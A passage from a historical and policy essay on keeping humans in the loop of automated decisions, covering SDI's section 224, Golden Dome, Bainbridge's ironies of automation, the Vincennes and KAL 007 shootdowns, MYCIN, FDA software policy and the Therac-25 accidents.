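Officials promised that a human would make the decision, but they had not worked out what else that person would do. Fletcher's team had proposed a separate "semiautonomous" battle management system for each layer of the defence, with its own sensors, weapons, computers and rules of engagement. The computers would assign weapons to targets and recalculate whenever the situation changed significantly. The Department of Defense summary mentioned options for the commander in every phase. It also said that authorities outside the system would need information to act on "weapons release", but did not explain how they would do so within a few seconds.

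A later report on battle management, which the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association produced for the SDI office, was blunter. It argued that a team of officers could not possibly run many parts of the battle, because there would be too much information, too much of it would be uncertain, and events would move too fast. It predicted that in the first version of the system people would make some of the choices about which weapons to use, but that computers would eventually make those choices too.

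Fletcher's team considered an attack by 3,000 missiles. An officer who had 28 seconds to approve all the shots individually would have to approve more than 100 a second. The promise of a human decision could therefore only mean a decision to start the battle or to attack large groups of missiles.

Five years after Reagan's speech, and nearly four years after Cooper had dismissed the senators' questions as hypothetical, contractors had barely begun to study how people would control the system. Dale Seastrom, who managed SDI programmes at Ford Aerospace, told The Christian Science Monitor that he knew of "virtually no work" on the subject. His company, hoping for future contracts, was paying for a prototype control centre in Colorado. Seastrom wanted to find out whether a human could turn on the system in time for the boost phase and whether people had any role in selecting weapons.

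### Section 224

Critics had long argued that the defence would have to respond so quickly that computers would end up controlling it. Congress answered them with an amendment to the annual defence bill, which became law on 4 December 1987. Congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". The name was presumably a joke about Jim Bakker's television ministry, also called PTL, which was already notorious after he resigned in a scandal that March.

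The amendment became section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), Public Law 100-180. It applies to command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. No federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of any such system that would let the defence start firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

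The word "affirmative" is important because it requires a human in the loop, and the power to veto a launch is not enough. A defence that fired after 58 seconds unless the commander pressed a stop button would break the law, even if the commander was watching and able to press it.

Congress also regulated what agencies could develop, which is stricter than regulating how officers use a finished system. Suppose engineers built a defence with a manual setting for peacetime and an automatic setting for emergencies. Even if the president promised never to use the automatic setting, the system would still be able to fire by itself. On the natural reading of section 224, the agency should not have paid for it. Restricting development avoids the danger that someone will switch the system to automatic during a crisis.

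Abrahamson told Bumpers that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans. "Man will make the final engagement decision," he wrote. The law could still matter, because such a promise is easy to make before anyone has built a system. If tests had later shown that commanders were always too slow, his successors would have had a strong reason to automate the order, and section 224 would have required them to ask Congress first.

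The rule was demanding because Congress insisted on a human decision even though the delay might make the first layer of defence useless. The other arguments for delegation had mostly concerned systems that could work reasonably well with some human delay. Congress accepted the risk that more real missiles would get through in return for protection against a computer starting a battle by mistake. That was a reasonable choice while the United States could still deter an attack with its own missiles. It would have been harder to justify if the country had given up those missiles and come to rely on the shield, as Reagan hoped it eventually might.

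### Who may give the order?

Section 224 does not name the president or define "an appropriate level of authority", so the executive branch has a good deal of room to choose. SDI researchers thought politicians might have to approve using the defence in peacetime, although they weren't sure how. In periods of high tension, the president might delegate the authority to the system's military commander.

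Such delegation seems to satisfy the law, which requires only an affirmative human decision and doesn't specify the person's rank. A colonel who looks at the sensor reports and orders the interceptors to fire has made such a decision, and a president who is asleep or on an aeroplane can hardly do so within 28 seconds. But Tsongas and Biden had asked whether the *president* could make an informed decision, and delegation doesn't give them the answer they were looking for.

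It is harder to say how far in advance the person may decide. A president could tell the computers on Monday to fire at any missile launched from the Soviet Union before Friday, and that would be a human decision. But if such a decision were enough to satisfy section 224, an engineer could comply by having someone switch on an automatic system once and leave it running for years. The law would then be pointless, because every automatic system starts with someone deciding to switch it on.

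The wording is less clear about cases between those. A commander might release the weapons for ten minutes after receiving an ambiguous report, or for an hour at the worst point of a crisis. A commander who gives the order earlier knows less about what the weapons will shoot at. Ten minutes seems much easier to reconcile with the law than a week, but Congress did not set a limit.

Designers would have a reason to want early orders, because an enemy might jam or destroy the links to a group of satellites in the decentralised design that the Heritage Foundation defended. The human order could not then reach those satellites, and under section 224 they would have to hold their fire. The Heritage Foundation thought that several different means of communication would make the links more secure. It would be cheaper to authorise the weapons to fire before the enemy could cut the links, but the satellites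 might then be fighting on an old order that nobody could withdraw.

### How much may one order release?

The law requires a person's decision before the defence may "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire". This probably means that a person has to start the shooting, after which the computers may select targets and fire again without further approval. A strict reader could apply the requirement to every shot, since each one directs fire at a new target. But people could not have approved every shot in the battle the planners had in mind, and Abrahamson would not have welcomed the amendment if he had read it that way.

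A single human decision could cover a very large battle. Suppose the commander sees four missiles rising and orders the defence to fire. Two minutes later, the sensors falsely report 400 more launches from the other side of the country. The first order may have been sensible, but it is unclear whether it should also release weapons against the 400 or whether the system needs a new order from the commander.

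A more recent U.S. Senate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), deals with this problem more precisely. Its definition of a "specific target group" includes, for example, a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model. In missile defence, a similar distinction would let an officer approve an attack on the four missiles now rising from one field, but not on every missile that might rise later. The officer would have to decide again about the 400. This would protect against a false report during a real attack, but would add another delay.

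Section 224 also covers only the early phases of flight, when human approval is hardest to obtain. A system that fired automatically at warheads in midcourse or over American territory would not violate it. This is odd if the aim was to put people where they could be most useful, because midcourse offers the most time to engage a target and the best chance to compare satellite data with radar.

The critics' fears probably explain this. Nobody in 1984 was asking Cooper whether a person could intervene during midcourse. Boost-phase weapons would also fire over or near the other country, where a mistake would look much more like an attack. An interceptor fired by mistake over North Dakota would probably alarm Moscow less. The terminal phase is short too, and a delay then could let a warhead destroy a city, so a designer would have a strong argument for automation.

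Another difficult case is a satellite that has to protect itself. A space-based interceptor may have little time to destroy an approaching anti-satellite weapon. Section 224 limits how a boost-phase defence may open fire and does not specify the target, so it seems to require a human decision here as well. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that the law concerns defence against ballistic missiles, and that a satellite's self-protection is a separate system. Congress gave no definitions that would resolve the disagreement.

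Congress also provided no way to enforce the rule. If an agency interpreted it very loosely, a private citizen who sued would probably face the same trouble Clifford Johnson had when he sued over launch on warning. The practical remedy is for members of Congress to question officials about the design and refuse to fund it.

### Golden Dome

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Pentagon closed the SDI office two years later without putting any interceptors in orbit, but section 224 remained law. A government compilation dated 6 February 2025 still printed it as current, next to a note that Congress had repealed section 222 of the same act. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10* also record no repeal of section 224. They describe it in the past tense, but they do the same for section 223, which the compilation also prints as current. The section 224 that Congress repealed in December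 2024 was part of a different act, passed in 2002, and concerned reports on missile defence flight tests.

The law had little to restrict until the United States returned to the idea of shooting down missiles from space. In December 2017 Congress directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop, if funded, a layer of space-based interceptors with a regional focus and the ability to hit missiles in the boost phase. The agency was to plan for a possible live test in 2022 if the technology was ready and affordable. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, soon named Golden Dome, which would include large numbers of space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase defence.

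Section 224 applies to Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors for as long as the section remains law. Its operative sentence covers every federal agency and does not mention SDI, so the argument that it lapsed with the SDI programme is weak, even though its heading refers to the "SDI architecture". The designers of the interceptors' command system must therefore include a human decision to fire, and an officer's power to cancel an automatic attack would not be enough.

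Section 224 would not cover everything in Golden Dome. The programme is also meant to stop cruise missiles, but the law applies only to ballistic missiles. It also does not cover interceptors meant to hit warheads in midcourse or near their targets. It is unclear whether the law applies to a missile fired at an American base abroad, since defending the base may not count as "strategic defense".

The time limits of the 1980s still apply to the boost phase. A modern solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for roughly three minutes, so an interceptor that needs two minutes to reach it must launch within the first minute. Better sensors and faster computers can leave the commander more of that minute to decide. A small attack would also be more manageable. With ten missiles rising instead of 3,000, an officer with 28 seconds could at least look briefly at where each one came from.

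Some present-day proposals would give the designers more freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for "time-critical defensive systems". A boost-phase interceptor would be an obvious candidate for the exception. Section 224 sets no minimum time, so an officer could comply by approving an attack after one second, but it has no exception for urgency. If the officer does not answer before the missiles' engines burn out, the interceptors have to stay where they are.

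## Does a person in the loop make the decision safer?

Several people who studied human supervision in the 1980s doubted that a person's approval would make a computer's decision much safer. Their work seriously challenges the remedy Congress chose for missile defence.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes what happens to chemical plant operators and airline pilots after engineers automate most of their work. Designers regard operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate everything they can. Operators keep "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Usually they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

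Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who wants to raise a temperature makes a few small adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner turns the control too far, then overcorrects, and the temperature swings around the target. After months of only watching the computer, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators mostly take over after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual and they are out of practice.

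Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. An operator who rushes to the controls because of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can require operators to log the readings, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

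The company installed the computer because it could weigh more measurements than a person, and faster. Even an alert operator therefore can't repeat the calculation in time to check it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it would be good enough to review it. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way "an impossible task".

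NORAD's officers had one advantage over the operators Bainbridge described. They held more than 1,500 routine conferences in 1979, which gave them constant practice in deciding what a signal meant. Bainbridge thought that frequent alarms gave operators this kind of practice, and that the most successful automatic systems might therefore need the most spending on training. A warning system that almost never raised a false alarm would give its officers very little practice in rejecting one.

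She suggested remedies, such as letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or training them on simulators. She also thought that if someone was to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer might have to make them more slowly, by methods a person could follow. These measures had drawbacks. In one study, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her complaint to training, procedures and design, the usual remedies for human error. They argue that these can also enlarge the problem.

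For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response rather than a person. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. People arguing about missile defence and launch on warning tended to skip this option and debate whether an officer or a computer should decide in the 28 seconds.

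### A button and a light

Thompson concluded that people would have to stay in the loop of any consequential system for the foreseeable future, but he warned that even requiring this was difficult. If a person's only task was "pushing a button in response to a light", that person provided no useful supervision. He considered it an open question how to design a system that had useful supervision.

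How much safer a human in the loop makes the decision depends on what that person does. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning computer reports a false attack once every ten years. An officer who investigates each warning and catches nine in ten false ones lets one through every hundred years. An officer who acts on every warning without checking it lets one through every ten years, the same as if the computer had acted alone.

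Adding a second officer may not help much either. If each officer misses one false warning in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred will get past both. But if they look at the same screen, or the second trusts the first, they will mostly miss the same warnings, and the second check will add very little.

Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a pacifist, took this worry to a NATO workshop in Berchtesgaden, Bavaria, in September 1987. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989) recalled that the participants wanted to add help programs to military command computers, some of them based on expert systems. He imagined an operator with only moments to respond who presses the help key and reads a recommendation to press the red button. If people always follow such advice, he wrote, "the loop is closed almost as effectively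 as if humans weren't involved".

Borenstein also opposed a plan to train operators on the live command computers, with a line on the screen telling them they were in a simulation. An operator might overlook the line, or a programming error might leave it there when the weapons were real. NORAD had already mistaken a test for an attack in November 1979. When a civilian dismissed one of his concerns as too improbable to discuss, the military officers took Borenstein's side. The workshop advised against this kind of training in some settings and concluded that AI was not "yet" ready for such systems, a compromise with researchers who wanted their funding to continue.

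### The people on duty

Lloyd Dumas, an economist, thought supporters of human control should consider the people who actually did the work, rather than the alert and sober officer they usually had in mind. In a November 1980 article, which Vigre Lundius (2004) quotes in *Human Factor and the risk of Nuclear War*, he argued that permanently avoiding nuclear disaster required perfection, but "in the world of human beings, perfection is unachievable".

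*Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) reports that the American military permanently removed almost 20,000 people from nuclear duty for drug abuse between 1975 and 1990, and almost 7,000 more for alcohol abuse, or about 1,700 a year in total. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, also included psychological and other problems, and counted about 5,000 removals a year from Defense Department records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). A spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its programme.

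The removal figures are hard to interpret. A large number may reflect thorough screening as well as a troubled force, and the figures include guards and technicians who would never judge a missile warning. Drug use in the military was also falling. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, cited a 1980 survey in which 27 percent of American military personnel had used drugs in the previous 30 days, while *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* gives about 14 percent for 1985. Neither survey was limited to people who worked with nuclear weapons.

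Dumas's point about boredom applies to sober people as well. Guarding weapons and watching radar screens is dull because almost nothing happens, and the rare moment that matters comes without warning. The problem has persisted. Gronlund (2014), in *Drugs, Lies, and Nuclear Missiles*, reported that the Air Force had suspended 34 missile officers for cheating on their monthly proficiency tests and had twice caught others napping with the blast doors open.

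This evidence supports the military planners who compared a program with the tired officer it would replace, since not every officer would do as well as Petrov. But it doesn't show that a computer would do better alone, because removing the operator still leaves the designer's mistakes, which Bainbridge considered a major source of trouble.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time an Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. Seven minutes after takeoff the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it, believing it was an F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship. All 290 people on board the Airbus died.

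The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis also recorded its data on magnetic tape, so the Navy's investigators could compare what the system had measured with what the crew said they had seen. The table draws on Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Distances are in nautical miles.

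| Local time | Aegis data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft 47 miles away, with a code that civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it unknown and assumes it is hostile |
| 10:20 | Climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | An operator announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | Climbing through 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The ship tells its commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
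| 10:22 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Rogers holds his fire. An operator says the aircraft is losing height |
| 10:23 | Climbing through 11,230 feet at 371 knots, 16 miles away | Reports of falling altitude reach Rogers, who decides to fire |
| 10:24 | At 12,950 feet and 385 knots when the first missile leaves, 10 miles away | Several people remember an altitude of 7,800 feet or less, and one a speed of 445 knots |

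The aircraft climbed all the way. The crew could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by radar, so they relied partly on the codes that aircraft transponders send in reply to a ship's signal. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code.

The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which set his equipment to receive replies from that spot. The setting did not follow the aircraft, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. When a military transponder at the airport replied, its code appeared on his indicator while he still had the airliner selected, although the airliner was by then miles away.

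According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the printed flight schedule to see whether an airliner was due and found none listed. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

Nobody has fully explained the reports of falling altitude. One petty officer, who had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, called out warnings at every gap on the internal voice circuit and was reportedly yelling towards the end. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude. The remembered altitude of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell towards the sea.

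The system's design may have contributed. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then relabelled it 4131. Within minutes, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. One sailor on the *Vincennes* selected that track for five seconds. Some later analysts suspect that people who asked about 4474 got the second aircraft's speed and altitude. The inquiry did not draw that conclusion, but it would help explain why a crew member remembered 445 knots when the airliner was flying at about 380.

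### The inquiry and its critics

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist told the inquiry that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might have distorted what the crew perceived. In scenario fulfillment, people who expect an attack can unconsciously fit the evidence to it. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was flying towards the ship without answering repeated warnings. Its pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency.

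Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. But he also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data from the ship's computers. This counts against the expectation that people will correct the machine, because here the crew passed on errors that the computers had not made.

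Senior officers disagreed about how much those errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. He censured the officer who had passed it to Rogers without checking his own console. The officer said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude had been decisive. He argued that even an unidentified aircraft would have counted as a possible attacker, and that one at 13,000 feet could still have dived on the ship. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and the secretary of defense agreed.

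The press took the finding as clearing the computer. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. Later accounts often blame the computer instead. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, wrote that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much to object, but the tapes contradict this. Her other example, the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, is a better case of misplaced trust in a machine.

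Crowe conceded that the machine could have helped more. The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To learn whether it was climbing, someone had to read changing numbers on a smaller console or ask another person. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was going up or down.

Other critics thought the inquiry's account began too late. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, wrote in 1989 that the *Vincennes* had behaved too aggressively in the weeks before. In 1992 *Newsweek* reported that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which Crowe then acknowledged. If Rogers had not pursued the gunboats so close to a busy airport, he would have had more than three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to shoot after learning of the aircraft.

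The *Sides* had been tracking the same aircraft. Carlson judged that it was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship, he saw no sign of an attack radar, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his crew recognised its code as civilian. The crew weren't fighting gunboats, and nobody on board had announced that the aircraft was an F-14 based on the ship's own readings.

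It doesn't follow that Aegis should have made the decision. If the crew had programmed it to fire at any aircraft that left Bandar Abbas, flew straight at the ship, ignored warnings and came within 10 miles, it would have fired at Flight 655, which met all those conditions. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the flight, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian routes too. Somebody would still have had to decide how much risk to accept for the ship and how much for the airliners, although the programmers could at least have discussed it calmly beforehand.

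### Where a veto was already normal

Aegis could fire automatically. Its crew could set conditions, such as a target's speed, height and direction, and choose how much the system would do when a target met them. In the more manual settings, a person picked the target and gave the order to fire. In the most automatic setting, the system launched missiles at anything that met the conditions unless someone stopped it. That setting was meant for a mass attack by Soviet missiles on the open ocean, where there would be few airliners and more targets than people could handle. On 3 July the *Vincennes* had a human in the loop. Rogers turned a key to permit the launch, and another crew member pressed a button to authorise firing.

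The Navy had gone further with the Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar that served as a ship's last defence. In automatic mode it searched for incoming missiles, picked out the dangerous ones, fired about 50 rounds a second, tracked its own shells and corrected its aim. The crew could veto this by ordering it to hold fire.

Few people objected, mostly for good reasons. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last mile in a little over five seconds, so a gun that needed human approval would often fire too late. The task was also narrow, because almost anything small that flies straight at a warship at that speed and distance is a weapon, whereas an aircraft 10 miles away is harder to identify. The shells' short range limited the harm from a mistake. In February 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri*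 had released to decoy missiles. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed nobody.

Caution could be more dangerous than automation. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Supporters of automation had warned of cases like this, in which a machine might have saved lives if the crew had let it work. The usefulness of a veto also depends on the decision to switch the system on. On the *Vincennes*, one Phalanx was out of order on 3 July and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" selected, so somebody would have had to release it before it could shoot.

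### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

The crew of the *Vincennes* had little time to decide, but a few more minutes might not have prevented the disaster. Soviet air defence had more than two hours to identify Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and still shot it down.

On 1 September 1983, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin. According to Dumas, the Soviet officers tracking it were strongly predisposed to see it as an American spy plane because it was crossing a secret military area. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night. A Soviet fighter shot the airliner down just before it would have been back over international waters, killing all 269 people aboard. Borning took the incident as a sign that the Soviet command system had problems.

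The human in this loop, the fighter pilot Gennadi Osipovich, was close enough to see the target. He told *The New York Times* in 1996 that he had seen two rows of windows and had known the plane was a civilian type. He did not tell his controllers, and they did not ask. He reasoned that a military service could easily convert such a plane for its own use. He could have challenged his superiors' assumption, but they used him only to carry out the order.

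The airliner's crew also fits Bainbridge's account. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the pilots had failed to notice for about five hours that the autopilot was holding a constant compass heading instead of following the planned route. The pilots had instruments that could have shown the error, but they expected the autopilot to be on course and nothing prompted them to check.

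### What useful supervision requires

These cases suggest that a person adds much safety only if they have enough time to investigate, information that does not come from the system under review, practice at making the decision, and real freedom to refuse.

The officers who rejected NORAD's false warnings in 1980 had several minutes and could check the display against the satellites and radars. Rogers also had a few minutes, but spent most of them on the gunboats. He asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed that he could fire after warning the aircraft. Less had no usable data link and could not check the identification himself, so involving him added no evidence.

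Practice has to include cases in which the right answer is to do nothing. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. A sailor would have learned from this that a challenged aircraft was almost never civilian. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the approaching drones flew like airliners. Habits formed in training can also persist when the situation changes. Dumas described a British pilot who had flown the same training missions for eight years, forgot that his missiles were live this time, and destroyed a Royal Air Force Jaguar.

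Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to check from outside. Nobody ordered Rogers to fire, but he knew that the captain of the *Stark* had lost his command for failing to defend the ship when it was attacked. After that attack, commanders had received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. An officer who expects punishment for wrongly holding fire and sympathy for wrongly firing is not entirely free to choose. Bainbridge described a different pressure at a plant where operators switched to manual control at night, and so stayed in practice, unless managers were there to stop them.

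Recent research on AI advice supports parts of this list and suggests that it is incomplete. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85 percent.

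They had relevant training, the patient's details and more than 12 minutes a case, and they were free to disagree with the computer. Bad advice still made their answers worse. Having people write down their own answer before they see the computer's may help, because the advice then cannot affect how they first read the evidence. But this takes time, so it would not help a commander who has only 28 seconds.

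New evidence also suggests that skills fade when people rely on automation. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the system. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but the drop appeared within months and is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

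More accurate AI makes it harder for the person checking it to stay practised and alert. A doctor who sees ten patients a day will correct a system about once a day if its advice is wrong in one case out of ten, and so will stay in practice. If the advice is wrong in one case out of a thousand, far fewer patients will get bad advice, but the doctor will go about a hundred working days between errors and have little reason to expect one on any given day.

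## How was the question settled in hospitals, cockpits, power plants and markets?

The French act of 1978 restricted automatic judgements of people's conduct but not most other civilian uses of computers. Hospitals, power companies, airlines and stock exchanges decided for themselves how much authority to give computers, and they did not always give less where more lives were at risk. A physician could ignore a program that prescribed as well as a specialist, but the pilot of an Airbus A320 could not overrule the computers that limited how steeply it banked.

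### MYCIN against the specialists

Programs that recommend antibiotics are hard to score because specialists disagree about the right treatment. In an early trial of MYCIN on blood infections, the judges also knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by asking several outside experts to rate advice from the program and from human prescribers without telling them which was the program's.

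A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on written summaries of the cases. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, unaware that a computer had written ten of them. They could accept a prescription as equivalent to their own choice or as a reasonable alternative, or reject it.

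| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators agreed (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
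| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored only 65 percent, but no human did better, and the evaluators often disagreed with one another. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, too small to mean much, but the result is still good evidence that the program could match specialists on cases like these. MYCIN also recommended fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. They had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

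The test began after a person had examined the patient and decided what to write down. In one case the summary mentioned purple spots on the skin, an important sign of meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues said that MYCIN would have recommended treatment for it even if the physician had missed the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested that disease. That is reassuring about one sign, but ten cases can't show how often a missed sign would have mattered.

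MYCIN never went into routine use. Physicians read on its opening screen, reproduced in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, that its purpose was "to advise you". Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept it, what it would cost, who would be legally liable and whether patients would do better. A consultation also required a long session of typing at a terminal, and few wards had one. Nobody had much reason to let the program prescribe by itself, since a patient with an infection can wait the minute or so that a physician needs to approve a drug, whereas the same delay in missile defence could have made the whole first layer useless.

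Thompson observed that every existing expert system of any complexity served only as an adviser, with people filtering its decisions.

### "Competent human intervention"

American regulators gave companies a practical reason to keep humans in the loop. On 25 September 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy on software. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists the products that the policy exempted from registration and from the requirement to notify the agency before sale. They included general-purpose software, programs that practitioners wrote for their own practice, programs for teaching and research, and programs that left an opportunity for competent human intervention. If a program excluded such intervention, the company had to at least notify the agency.

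According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996), a second draft in 1989 explained that the exemption was for software meant to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", for example where a clinician could use experience to check the output. Under that test, a company could have sold something like MYCIN as an adviser with very little oversight, but it would have had to go to the FDA first if it had connected the same rules to a drug pump.

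The test makes sense if the clinician can catch the program's mistakes. Bainbridge doubted that people who supervise computers can do this, and by 1996 the FDA had come to share the doubt. It was finding it harder to tell when practitioners understood a program well enough to notice a significant error, and it announced that it was reconsidering the policy. The drafts nevertheless guided the agency for almost 20 years.

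Congress wrote a similar test into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation, but only if its purpose includes letting professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the complaint that increasingly inscrutable algorithms are "eroding" this exception because reviewers can't meaningfully second-guess them. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, likewise considers a nominal human in the loop insufficient if clinicians can't detect errors or have no time to look for them.

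### The Therac-25

The lenient policy covered software sold by itself. Software inside a medical machine fell under the rules for the machine. While the FDA was drafting its policy, it was also dealing with the Therac-25 accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) called them the most serious computer-related accidents to date, at least outside the military.

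The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam ran without the target in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

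An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL gave the Therac-25's computer more of the responsibility for safety and did not duplicate all the protective hardware. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing routines from an older machine. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It listed the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as one in 100 billion, with no justification for the figure. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave patients massive overdoses on six known occasions, and some of the patients died.

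Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator had typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program registered the correction and another did not, so the turntable moved to the position for electrons but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. In March the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which its manual did not explain. The machine often paused for trivial faults, and the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again.

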